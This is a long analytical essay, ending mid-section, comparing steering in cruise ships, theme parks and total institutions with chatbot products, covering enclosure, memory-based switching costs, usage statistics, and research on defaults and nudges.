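# How designed settings steer behaviour unnoticed: cruise ships, total institutions and conversational AI

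## Total institutions, leisure settings and the claim about hidden steering

On a cruise ship, in a casino or in a theme park, one company arranges nearly everything around its customers: the rooms and corridors, the times of meals and shows, the wording of signs, and the manner of the staff. The setting of a choice is everything the operator arranges around it. Steering means arranging the setting so that people choose what the operator prefers more often than they otherwise would. Sociologists and criminologists have described such steering in buildings for decades. The question of steering now also arises for conversational AI products, or chatbots, because the company behind a chatbot also arranges the screen, the timing and much of the wording.

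A well-known claim about leisure settings holds that tourists may not know that anyone is controlling them, because the designers built the place to manipulate them subtly. The wording comes from an online encyclopaedia entry, which cites a 1997 book chapter by the sociologists George Ritzer and Allan Liska. People most often credit the claim to an earlier sociologist, Erving Goffman. *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, an online selection from his books, lists ships alongside army barracks as places organised for work and does not mention holidaymakers. The misattribution matters because Goffman wrote about places where people know very well that others control them.

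### Goffman's definition

Goffman set out the idea of the total institution in *Asylums* (1961), four essays that draw on his study of a mental hospital. He probably took the term from lectures by a fellow sociologist, Everett Hughes. He defined a total institution as a place where a large number of people in the same position live and work, cut off from the rest of society for a considerable time, and share "an enclosed, formally administered round of life". Every institution, he observed, takes some of its members' time and interest and gives them something of a world in return, but a few do this to a much greater degree than any others. These often have physical barriers, such as locked doors, high walls, barbed wire, cliffs, water, forests or moors.

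In ordinary modern life a person sleeps, plays and works in different places, with different people and under different authorities, and no overall plan joins the three. In a total institution the barriers between them break down. Goffman describes the breakdown through four features:

- All of life goes on in one place and under one central authority.
- People spend each part of the day in a large batch of others, and the staff treat everyone in the batch alike and require them to do the same thing together.
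- A tight timetable leads from one activity to the next, and officials impose it from above through formal rules.
- The activities all belong to a single plan, which is supposed to serve the official aims of the institution.

Each feature also occurs elsewhere. Goffman concedes that a farm family may do everything inside one fence, but the family is not led through its day in a crowd of similar people. He also describes a split between a large managed group, whom he calls inmates, and a small supervisory staff, who often work an eight-hour day and belong to the outside world.

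He sorts total institutions into five rough groupings. Homes for the blind, the aged, orphans and the poor care for people whom society regards as incapable and harmless. Mental hospitals, tuberculosis sanatoria and leprosy hospitals care for people who cannot look after themselves and are also an unintended threat to others. Jails, prisoner-of-war camps and concentration camps protect the community against what it sees as deliberate danger, and the inmates' welfare is not the immediate concern. Ships belong to the fourth grouping, places that exist "the better to pursue some worklike tasks", along with barracks, boarding schools, work camps, colonial compounds and large mansions. The fifth consists of abbeys, convents and other retreats from the world.

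Goffman counts a mansion as a total institution only from the point of view of the people in the servants' quarters, not for the family upstairs. By the same reasoning, a ship is a total institution for its crew, who eat, sleep and work on board under one command, but not for cruise passengers, who do no work there, typically go home after about a week, and can skip the evening show without asking anybody. In Goffman's hospital, the staff go home after their shift while the inmates stay, whereas a cruise ship's staff stay on board when the customers leave. Dennett, writing about the identity of cruise-ship workers, notes that scholars have treated the ship as a total institution in Goffman's sense, and the description fits the workers well.

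Applying the term to passengers is still not plainly a mistake, since Goffman's concept allows for imperfect cases. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, read it as an ideal type, the sociologist Max Weber's name for a deliberately exaggerated description used as a standard for comparing real cases. Probably no actual institution fits it exactly. No institution is completely closed, either. Even a prison takes in staff, supplies, inspectors and visitors, and sends out former prisoners, mailbags and rubbish. But Jones and Fowles also complain that the term has become a catch-phrase, which people apply unthinkingly to particular prisons and mental hospitals. A holiday cruise is much further from the ideal type than either of those.

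Goffman puts ships at sea and religious retreats in the same class as concentration camps, and he calls everyone in them inmates, including nuns and soldiers. In *The Politics of Presentation*, Becker (2007) thinks Goffman did this deliberately, to keep ready-made moral judgments out of his vocabulary. Establishments can then be placed on a scale by how much of a person's time they control. A tennis club is low on the scale, a family is higher, and a total institution is near the top. Placing a cruise ship on this scale does not by itself condemn it. A chatbot could be placed there too, presumably near the bottom, since its user can close it at any moment.

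*Asylums* does not support the claim that tourists are controlled without realising it, because Goffman's inmates know who runs their day. As Jones and Fowles retell it, the new arrival may lose his own clothes, receive a number and a uniform, recite his life history and bathe without privacy. The staff withhold information from him and may leave rules unstated, so that he breaks them without knowing it, but everybody in the building can see that he is under control.

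### Ritzer and Liska's chapter

Ritzer was already known for "McDonaldization", his word for the spread through society of the fast-food restaurant's four principles: efficiency, calculability, predictability and control. In 1997 he and Liska applied the idea to tourism in a chapter on what they called "McDisneyization". The encyclopaedia entry cites page 106 of the collection containing it, and that page is in their chapter. The chapter is best known through later citations, and the writers who cite it report less about hidden control than a reader of the popular sentence would expect.

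Rojek and Urry, who edited *Touring Cultures* (2002, electronic edition), summarise Ritzer and Liska's argument as being that tourist sites have become places where people look for predictable, efficient, calculable and controlled experiences. *The Disneyization of society* (Bryman, 1999), which proposes a rival concept, notes that Ritzer and Liska leave "McDisneyization" undefined. Bryman reads them as treating Disney mainly as the company that carried McDonald's principles into tourism. He credits them with one suggestion about cruise ships, that they are increasingly becoming themed. Later research on cruise tourism also cites the chapter as saying that passengers and employees follow a script, and that tourists want their holidays to be as controlled as their everyday lives.

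That last point is in tension with the claim about manipulation. People who seek a holiday that somebody else has made predictable must know, at least roughly, that somebody else is in charge, and they like it. The same people may well still not know the details, such as why the route to the restaurant passes the shops. But neither the editors nor Bryman, in describing the chapter, mentions any test of what passengers notice, so the claim that tourists are unaware should count as a plausible interpretation by sociologists, not a finding.

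Others have since applied Goffman's idea to passengers more directly. The Canberra Times' *social control works wonders*, an opinion piece, counts the tourist cruise ship among closed communities, along with boarding schools, military bases and a winter station in Antarctica. Its author points out that residents far outnumber supervisors in most such places, and takes this to suggest that control rests more on cooperation than on force. Cambridge Scholars Publishing's *Book in Focus* presents a book whose author used Goffman's idea to study life on a container ship while travelling as a passenger from Sydney to Philadelphia. A single voyage cannot establish much about cruise passengers in general. A much fuller version of the point about cooperation comes from a theme park.

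### How Disney World keeps order

*From the Panopticon to Disney World* (Shearing and Stenning, 1984) treats Disney World in Florida as an example of private policing. The panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard can watch every cell, stands for the old, open kind of discipline. The paper describes the new kind by following a visitor in from the car park.

Smiling young employees and road markings direct the driver to a parking space. The employees remind the driver to lock the car and remember the row, for instance "Donald Duck, 1". Visitors then take a train, and staff tell them to wait behind the guard rails, board in an orderly way and keep their arms inside. At the monorail, attendants sort the crowd into corrals that each hold just enough people for one compartment, taking care to keep families together. A gate blocks the platform edge until the train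 is in and the arriving passengers have got off on the other side. If the train is more than a minute or two late, someone explains why. Each time visitors move on to the next stage, someone wishes them a happy day. They have followed a few dozen sensible instructions by the time they reach the entrance.

Shearing and Stenning identify three methods of control in the park: constant instruction, physical barriers, and staff who watch everywhere and correct the smallest deviation. The barriers include the vehicles, some of which lock riders in once they start to move. The park is unusual because most of this does not look like control. Nearly every pool, fountain and flower garden is there both to please the eye and to turn visitors away from one spot or towards another. Every employee keeps order while doing some other, visible job. Shearing and Stenning insist that the visible functions are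 genuine, since the gardens are beautiful, the rails protect people and the staff help. This makes the control hard to see, because a visitor who wonders what a flower bed is for already has a true answer and no reason to look for a second one.

They then argue that control becomes consensual. The batching keeps families together on the platform, as parents want, and also guarantees that every child arrives with an adult who will keep them in line. Adults put up with the corrals for their children's safety and feel grateful to the company for its concern, and their gratitude gives the company authority in other situations too. The company's underlying aim is profit, but it pursues profit together with aims that the visitors share, so it seldom has to force anyone. People will queue for hours, and the designers of many exhibits lead the queue close to the entrance several times so that those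 waiting glimpse the fun and feel that they are nearly there.

Disney can still use force, as Shearing learned when he visited the park with his daughter. She had a blister on her heel, so she took off her shoes and walked barefoot. Within ten yards a guard approached them. He was dressed as a Bahamian police officer, in a white helmet and gloves, to match that part of the park, and at first they thought he was part of the scenery. He told them pleasantly that walking barefoot was not allowed, "for the safety of visitors". They replied that this visitor would be safer without shoes. The guard said that on Disney property the company decided what was safe for them, and that he would have to escort them out if she did not comply. She put her shoes back on so that they could stay, although this hurt her heel further.

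Until the blister brought them into conflict, the safety rule and the visitor's safety had required the same behaviour, so nobody could have said which of the two the park was enforcing. Shearing and Stenning conclude that the company's power comes from the physical force it can call on and its ability to take away something that visitors value. The second source is almost the opposite of a prison's power. The guard at Disney World threatened to make the visitors leave, whereas in Goffman's institutions, as Jones and Fowles point out, staff may use an inmate's refusal to cooperate as an excuse to detain him longer.

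The park also is not designed to remake anyone's character, and it works without information about the individual. In some of the newer exhibits of the time, the vehicle swivelled to direct the rider's gaze, and speakers in each seat created what Shearing and Stenning call "a seductive sense of intimacy", though every rider heard the same message. A chatbot differs in this respect because its replies depend on what each person has typed.

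The editor who reprinted the study warned that it contains no evaluative data. Shearing and Stenning did not count how many people a flower bed diverts or ask visitors what they thought it was for. They call the system "extraordinarily effective" based on what any visitor can see, which is large crowds behaving well, and they had no similar park without the gardens and corrals for comparison. The barefoot episode is a single event, told by one of the people in it. It shows that a rule presented as care can outlast the reason for it, but the study does not establish how often that happens or how many visitors mind.

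### Choice architecture, defaults, dark patterns and notice

The flower bed is a small piece of choice architecture, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in their book *Nudge* (2008). It covers how someone orders and describes options, and how easy they make each one to take. A canteen uses choice architecture when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on a low shelf at the back. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as an office printer's setting to print on both sides of the paper. Neither term implies harm, since the canteen has to put something at eye level and the printer has to print one way or the other.

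The term "dark pattern" implies harm. The British designer Harry Brignull coined it in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps, and it now covers any interface or conversational design that steers users against their own interests by deception, pressure or obstruction. For example, a shop's web page might show a countdown to the end of an offer, then restart it for the next customer, so that buyers hurry for no reason.

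People can notice steering at three levels. Suppose a woman at a theme park comes to a fork in the path with a flower bed on the right. At the first level, she sees the flower bed. At the second, she knows that the park planted it there to send the crowd left. At the third, she knows that she went left because of it and would otherwise have gone right. Nearly everyone reaches the first level, but the second requires some knowledge of the operator's intentions. The third is difficult even for an expert, because it requires knowing what the woman would have done without the flower bed.

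The popular claim about tourists fails to distinguish these levels. When Shearing and Stenning write that control goes unnoticed, they can only mean that people miss its purpose and its effect, since hardly anyone misses a physical feature such as a fountain. Noticing control also doesn't by itself free people from it. Shearing, a student of policing, understood what the guard was doing, but his daughter still put her shoes back on.

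### Influence and manipulation

Plenty of unnoticed influence is harmless, and some of it is welcome. Explaining what is wrong with the rest requires an account of manipulation, and *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, gives one. It defines manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Persuasion gives the listener reasons to weigh, while coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, and the victim knows it. A manipulator bypasses the judgement of the other person, who cannot allow for or resist an influence she is unaware of.

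This explains why it matters whether people would endorse an influence if they saw it. If the park put up a sign explaining that the flower bed was planted to keep people off the service road, most visitors would still go left. The influence did not depend on their ignorance, and they can stand by how they made their choice. If the bed had instead been planted to send families with tired children the long way round, past the ice cream, and the sign admitted this, some parents would be annoyed and some would turn right. Even though nobody lied and the ice cream was good, it is fair to call the arrangement manipulation for those parents, because it worked only as long as they did not understand it.

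One objection to the account is that much manipulation happens in full view. Suppose a man wants a friend to stay in for the evening, so he sighs and says it's fine, he is used to being alone. The friend sees what he is doing, resents it, and stays. Most people would call this guilt trip manipulation. If it is, manipulation doesn't have to be covert, and the fault must lie at least partly in the kind of pressure used. The objection seems right, and it means that an operator could disclose all its methods and still be manipulating people. Hidden influence that people would reject if they saw it is therefore one important kind of manipulation, and open pressure is another.

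The test of endorsement has its own weakness, because approval is poor evidence when the setting itself may have produced it. Jones and Fowles describe the ways Goffman thought hospital inmates cope. Some withdraw, some fight the system, some pay it lip service, and others are converted, sincerely accepting the institution's view of them. A converted inmate would endorse the regime if asked, yet Jones and Fowles regard his condition as "a kind of personal extinction". A week on a ship or a day in a theme park will hardly do that to anyone, but it is still better to ask people before they go in or well after they come out.

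## Enclosure: keeping people where one seller controls the options

The simplest way to steer customers is to put other sellers out of reach. A cruise passenger who wants a beer on the second night at sea can buy it from the cruise line or go without, even if she understands why this arrangement suits the line and resents the price. Enclosure therefore works even on people who have thought about it, unlike the flower bed at Disney World, which works best on visitors who don't think about it.

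### How a cruise line earns from enclosure

In *Spaces of Containment and Revenue Capture*, Weaver (2005) argues that the largest cruise ships, those for more than 2,000 tourists, are "spaces of containment" that companies build to capture revenue. The ship itself becomes the destination, where many tourists are inclined to spend their time and money. Weaver says the same of the private islands and beaches that cruise lines rent or buy in the Caribbean, and notes that containment also applies to the crew, who work under strict rules. The paper's extreme case is The World, a ship of condominiums. Its residents presumably wanted to live there, so containment in Weaver's sense can't mean holding people against their will.

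Carnival Corporation, the largest cruise company, explains in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to the American financial regulator, for the year to November 2025 that customers pay a deposit, generally several months ahead, and the balance before departure. The ticket typically covers the cabin, most meals, the pools and the shows. Drinks, the casino, shore excursions, internet access, the spa, the specialty restaurants and photographs generally cost extra. When the ship sails, the passenger has already paid the fare, and she has only one seller for everything else during the voyage.

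Royal Caribbean earned 1,431 million dollars in onboard revenue, meaning what a line earns beyond the ticket, in the first quarter of 2026, about 32 percent of its total of 4,452 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Carnival's share for 2025 was 35 percent, with 9.2 billion dollars from onboard revenue and 17.4 billion from tickets. Passengers spent 101.7 million days on Carnival's ships that year, so onboard revenue was roughly 90 dollars per person per day, although the category also includes some things that people don't buy on board, such as land tours before and after the cruise.

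These figures do not show how much of the spending results from enclosure. Hotel guests on land also drink at the hotel bar, though they can go elsewhere. Carnival earned 38 percent of its North American revenue from sources other than tickets but only 23 percent of its European revenue, although passengers in both markets are equally confined at sea. Something else must account for the gap, perhaps what the ticket includes or what passengers are used to buying.

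The profit is also hard to work out. *Destination Whatever*, an essay by the architecture collective Supersudaca published in Harvard Design Magazine about a decade ago, asserts that onboard sales have overtaken tickets as the main source of profit. Royal Caribbean does report direct costs of only $212 million against $1,431 million of onboard revenue. But it counts wages, food and fuel separately, so the direct costs leave out necessary expenses such as bar staff's pay.

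Enclosure can shape a purchase months before the voyage begins. Carnival sells many of the extras in advance, often in packages. Someone choosing a drinks package at home isn't yet enclosed, but she compares its price with prices at the ship's bar, not the supermarket, because she knows what she will be able to buy once she sails.

Passengers in port could normally buy from other sellers, which gives cruise lines a reason to own the port. Carnival owns or operates seven ports and islands, including Half Moon Cay and the new Celebration Key in the Bahamas. They received 7.4 million guests in 2025, when the company carried 13.6 million passengers, though some passengers may have visited more than one. Royal Caribbean has a 99-year lease on a peninsula in Haiti, which it calls Labadee. *Destination Whatever* describes fenced piers that lead passengers away from local neighbourhoods and towards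 areas the companies control, so that the lines can spend fewer days in official ports and keep more of the money. It puts cruise tourists at about 40 percent of the Caribbean's visitors but less than 10 percent of visitor spending. Some of that gap would exist even without private islands, because cruise tourists sleep and eat on the ship.

Lallani (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *The World on a Ship*, a history of Carnival, Royal Caribbean and Norwegian based on advertisements, newspaper articles and industry documents. As the ships became destinations, the lines created "a captive audience" and drew its spending away from the Caribbean. They also found ways to take money from passengers who went ashore. These sources are good evidence of what the companies were trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what passengers noticed.

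A company port is probably harder to notice as an enclosure than the sea. A passenger who walks down the pier at Amber Cove in the Dominican Republic or Puerta Maya in Mexico, both in Carnival's portfolio, may well believe that she has left the cruise line for the day. The islands also serve a genuine visible purpose, as the gardens at Disney World do. Plenty of families want a clean beach where nothing goes wrong, and Carnival points out that Celebration Key's location allows more energy-efficient routes.

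### What could enclose a chatbot user

Unlike a cruise passenger at sea, a chatbot user can switch to a rival in a few seconds. If anything keeps him from switching, it must be something he would lose by leaving or something that makes leaving seem unnecessary.

Stored memory is the most obvious candidate. Many chatbots now keep notes on a user's job, family, tastes and earlier conversations, which makes their replies more useful. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that this memory makes switching harder, because users have to teach a new system everything again. The difficulty is psychological as well as practical when the memory holds intimate disclosures or a person's ways of coping. The paper also predicts that this will concentrate the market in a few leading firms, unless people have strong rights to take their data with them. It proposes these effects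 but does not measure them.

Interviews in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, provide a little evidence on this point. One participant kept using Gemini for his hobbies because retraining another model would take too much effort. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds", he explained, whereas Claude would think he was a weirdo. But people in the study also moved work freely between models. One took an essay from ChatGPT to Claude for polishing, and another sent ChatGPT's output to Gemini for supporting evidence, then had ChatGPT check that evidence. Gemini's memory seems to have kept the birdwatcher from switching models for his hobbies, but not for much else.

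AI companies themselves talk about how hard it is to switch assistants, at least when the customer uses a rival's product. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* reminds readers that they have spent months teaching another AI how they work. Sanglaji (2026), writing for Google in *Make the switch*, concedes that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Both companies are advertising a solution, so they have a reason to make the problem sound real and the solution sound easy.

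Moving stored information to another chatbot is fairly easy. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can paste into their old chatbot to get a list of everything it has stored about them. They then paste the list into Claude's settings, and Claude selects the key information. Google offers the same method for Gemini, which can also import a person's whole chat history. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude, which may take up to a day, and upload it as a compressed file of up to 5 gigabytes. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations and that Meta now also accepts chat files from other services.

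Tools for importing a chatbot's memories still have gaps. Google does not offer its import tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, to people under 18, or for work accounts. Anthropic calls its own imports experimental and warns that Claude, which focuses its memory on work, may drop personal details. The paste-in method also relies on the old chatbot to list everything it holds, and the user can't easily check the list unless the old service displays its memory, as Claude does. A pasted list also doesn't carry over live connections. With permission, Gemini draws on a user's Gmail, Photos and Search history, and a user who switches would have to set up similar connections again, if the new service offers them.

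Tech and Social Cohesion says that chatbots are becoming hard to leave in the same way social media did, but faster. The comparison seems only partly right. People found social media hard to leave partly because everyone they knew was there, whereas switching chatbots doesn't cut them off from their friends.

Purchases inside the chat would make a chatbot more like a cruise ship. OpenAI tried this with Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods without leaving ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* notes that the company has since shut the feature down, and ChatGPT now sends shoppers out to Target, Walmart and Costco. Demand may still exist, since PYMNTS found that a third of consumers would most like to pay through a digital wallet linked to the AI platform. If OpenAI also brought other firms' apps into the chat, a user could choose a hotel, book it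 and complain about it in the same window. Even without a checkout, the range on offer can be narrower than it looks. Amazon has blocked ChatGPT's web crawlers, so a shopper in the chat may be missing a large part of the market without knowing it.

Chatbot answers can also enclose people by making it seem unnecessary to look elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a small but growing share of the public who get news directly from chatbots. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that this weekly share rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide in the institute's survey, and that only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources. Someone who stops at the answer stays within one company's selection of the news, although they are free to look elsewhere. But few people rely only on chatbots.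 EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* cites a 95 percent overlap between ChatGPT and Google users, and concludes that chatbots supplement search rather than replace it.

### How many people use more than one chatbot

If switching is easy, many people should be doing it, but two sources seem to disagree about whether they are. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 82.4 percent of users had used two or more chatbots in the past six months, and describes switching costs as negligible. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the app-tracking firm Apptopia, reports that 86 percent of American users used a single chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more.

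Much of the difference comes from who and what they counted. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, so they reached many software engineers and students. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia's figure of one in five people using several apps, but that figure apparently included anyone who had opened an app once.

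A poll of a representative sample falls in between. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which services they had used in the past week, and 31 percent named ChatGPT, 21 percent Gemini, 11 percent Microsoft Copilot and 8 percent Meta AI. The shares for all the services in the poll add up to about 85 percent, while Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) puts the share who had used any service at 50 percent, so users averaged about 1.7 services each. Some of them hardly chose the second one, since 61 percent of Copilot users reach it inside programs such as Word or Excel.

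Many people try several chatbots, but most settle on one app. They aren't necessarily stuck. Apptopia attributes the pattern to the products being so similar that most people don't need two. It also followed four groups of users who downloaded a rival's app, and three groups then spent more time with their old chatbot. Only the ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent less time on ChatGPT, by 13.5 percent. Habit may matter too. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched to it from a competitor, though people who have switched may be harder to please.

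People do leave a chatbot when they have a reason. PYMNTS, citing TechCrunch, reports a spike in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. In March, ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Cruise passengers who object to something their line has done can't leave until the next port.

### Goffman's four features, case by case

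Enclosure by a single seller is a much weaker condition than Goffman's total institution, which covers a person's whole day. The cases differ on his four features as follows.

| Feature | Prisoner | Crew member | Passenger | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of life in one place, under one authority | Yes. He sleeps, eats and works behind one wall, under one governor. | Yes. She sleeps, eats and works on board, under one command. | Largely, for a week or so. One company runs the cabin, meals and shows, but she can go ashore. | No. He sleeps, eats and works elsewhere, and the company runs one window on his screen. |
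| Life in a large batch whom staff treat alike | Yes. Officers count, feed and move prisoners together. | Largely. Crew in the same job share duties and rules. | In part. Crowds board and go ashore together, but she can dine alone or skip the show. | No. He writes alone, and the reply depends on what he wrote. |
| A tight timetable from above | Yes. Officers decide when he gets up, works, eats and goes back to his cell. | Yes. Managers set her shifts. | Weakly. The sailing time binds her, but most of the programme is optional. | No. He starts and stops when he likes. |
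| A single plan that serves the institution's official aims | Yes. The prison organises his day around custody and, supposedly, reform. | Yes. Her work and rest both serve the running of the ship. | In part. The line plans the holiday as a whole, but she picks from it. | Only inside the chat. The company designs the product to a plan, which does not cover the rest of his day. |

The first three features don't apply to the ordinary chatbot user, and the fourth applies to only a very small part of his life. ChatGPT users in Apptopia's data who had downloaded Claude spent an average of about 25 minutes in each app on days when they used it, while a cruise passenger is on the ship for all 24 hours. The result would be different for a prisoner who uses a chatbot in his cell, but in that case the prison confines him.

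Heavy use of a companion app, a chatbot that a company markets as a friend, partner or character, is the hardest case. Suppose a man talks to one at breakfast, on the bus, at lunch and until he falls asleep. He goes to it for jokes, for comfort after a bad day and for something like romance. This reduces the separation Goffman saw between the parts of an ordinary life. The man still has a job and a home, but much of what he once got from several people now comes through one company.

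He is still not an inmate. No official sets his hours, though he may keep them more faithfully than a prisoner would. The second feature applies to him less than to anyone else in the table, because the appeal of a companion is that it doesn't treat him as one of a batch. He is, however, more strictly tied to a single seller than any cruise passenger. A passenger can buy the same beer at another bar when she gets home, but no other company can sell him the same character. He could copy out the facts it holds about him, though an import tool that favours work over personal details would lose much of what he cared about, and the original company would keep the character's voice and manner.

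This case is uncommon, at least among adults. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 3 percent of American adults, and 7 percent of those under 30, ever use Character.ai, a service for talking to invented characters. In the Ipsos poll, 1 percent had used it in the past week, and heavy users can only be a fraction of those. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* argues that leaving is psychologically hard, which is most plausible for heavy users, but no measurement supports the argument.

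### Influence on people who are free to leave

Steering doesn't need enclosure, as Disney World suggests, since its visitors can go home at any time. There is now evidence from shopping that this is true of chatbots too. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a panel of people who had agreed to let a company record their browsing and their conversations with five AI assistants. It compared what they did at twenty large online retailers in the 24 hours after an assistant recommended a specific product there with their visits in earlier weeks.

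Visits to the named product rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers, which is still only about one answer in fifty. But on days when a person opened any product page at the store, 44 percent saw a product the assistant had named in their own answer. When Iannelli and Ai substituted a similar answer that the assistant had given to someone else, the match fell to 1.5 percent, so the match was not just due to the products being popular with everyone.

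Hardly any of this depended on keeping people inside the chat. After a recommendation, 89 percent of visits to the store showed no sign of having come through the assistant's link, and 54 percent followed an ordinary web search. People left the chatbot for a search engine, where they could have looked for anything, and often typed in the name they had just read.

The study is observational, and some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They do not disclose the size of the panel, and they tracked visits but not purchases. More importantly, an assistant can influence shoppers without steering them, as when it helps a runner by naming a good watch. The study does not show that the assistants favoured products whose sellers paid the assistants' operators, though advertising in chatbots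 makes that possibility more pressing.

It does show how much an operator could achieve without confining people. A cruise line can openly overcharge passengers for beer. A chatbot company that wanted to steer a runner to the wrong watch would have to rely on him not comparing it with others, but many people don't compare. Shoppers looked at two or more products in 31 percent of their visits after an answer, slightly more often than in their other visits. In the remaining 69 percent of visits after an answer, they looked at one product at most, though the rest of the shop was a click away.

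## Defaults: what happens when a person changes nothing

A default takes effect without any action, so it steers even people who never make a choice. Unlike a flower bed, it can also go unseen. A woman who has never opened her chatbot's settings page hasn't reached the first level of notice, which is seeing the feature, but every setting on that page still applies to her.

### Why people keep the default

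Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. The simplest is that changing a setting takes effort, and whoever designs the setting decides how much. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

People also read a default as a recommendation. A new employee whose firm has enrolled her in a pension plan may reasonably infer that somebody competent thought enrolling was a good idea. The inference is weaker if she distrusts the firm.

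Finally, people keep defaults because they measure losses from wherever they start. When an airline ticket comes with travel insurance, removing the insurance feels like giving up protection, whereas adding it to a ticket sold without it feels like spending money. Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so many will keep insurance that is already included but decline to add it at the same price.

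Whether a default manipulates people depends partly on which of these reasons leads them to keep it. The employee who follows an implied recommendation is using her judgement, and the default serves her well if the firm chose it with her interests in mind. If the firm chose it for its own profit, she has mistaken a sales decision for advice. Effort influences her without engaging her judgement about the pension, by making one answer more tiring to give than the other.

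### How large the effect is

The main estimate comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got the option unless they refused it, with an opt-in version. The opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their mean). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

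That is a big effect for such a small change, but it varied widely. The opt-out version clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten, and lowered uptake in two. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold weaker preferences as consumers. If so, defaults should be especially strong for software settings, which few people have a view about until someone asks.

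They also tried to find out which of the three reasons explained the effects of defaults. Two trained coders rated how far each study's design was likely to involve each reason. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the existing state of affairs, while ease made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against effort as a reason, because the ratings were rough and hardly any of the studies deliberately made opting out harder. A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), covered interventions that add or remove friction of all kinds. Those that changed the effort required had the largest average effect, at 0.52.

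*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on decision time, one of them with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A settings notice that appears while someone is trying to ask a question is much closer to the hurried condition.

### The dispute over nudges in general

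A default is one kind of nudge, a change in choice architecture that forbids nothing and barely changes prices. In 2022, researchers began to dispute openly whether nudges work at all. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022) and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In two replies in the same journal, other researchers argued that this average mostly reflected publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave the rest unpublished.

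One reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), combined several statistical models of which studies go unpublished and got a corrected average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The other, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), applied three correction methods and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) reports that a larger analysis, which pooled 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants, also found an average indistinguishable from zero after correction.

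But any correction for missing studies depends on an assumption about what those studies found. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that the models assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Because 91 percent of the estimates in the data are positive, the models imply that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The same data could also arise if most nudges have very little effect, a few have a large effect, and hardly any backfire. Replication Index therefore favours averaging only the true effects in the intended direction, which gives 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model.

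The objection to the assumption is a good one, but the replacement figure is less useful. An average that leaves out every nudge that backfired is bound to be positive, and a designer can't know in advance whether his own nudge will backfire. Both sides accept that effects differ greatly from nudge to nudge. Maier and colleagues found such differences in nearly every category and say that some nudges might be effective. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticised averaging such different interventions at all, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a reply on behalf of Maier and colleagues, agreed that the issue was important.

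A cleaner way to deal with unpublished studies is to obtain all of them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to government services. The units had kept a record of every trial, whether or not it worked. A typical trial tested a reworded letter or a reminder. The average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals. The 2022 paper estimates that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap, and that differences in the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. The 2020 working paper puts the median group at 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones.

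### What survives for defaults

The government figure of 1.4 points is almost no evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their main analysis, and only one trial had tested one. Government units usually lack the authority to change a default, which is one reason DellaVigna and Linos give for thinking that 1.4 points understates what behavioural science can do. A software company, however, can change a default for every user overnight.

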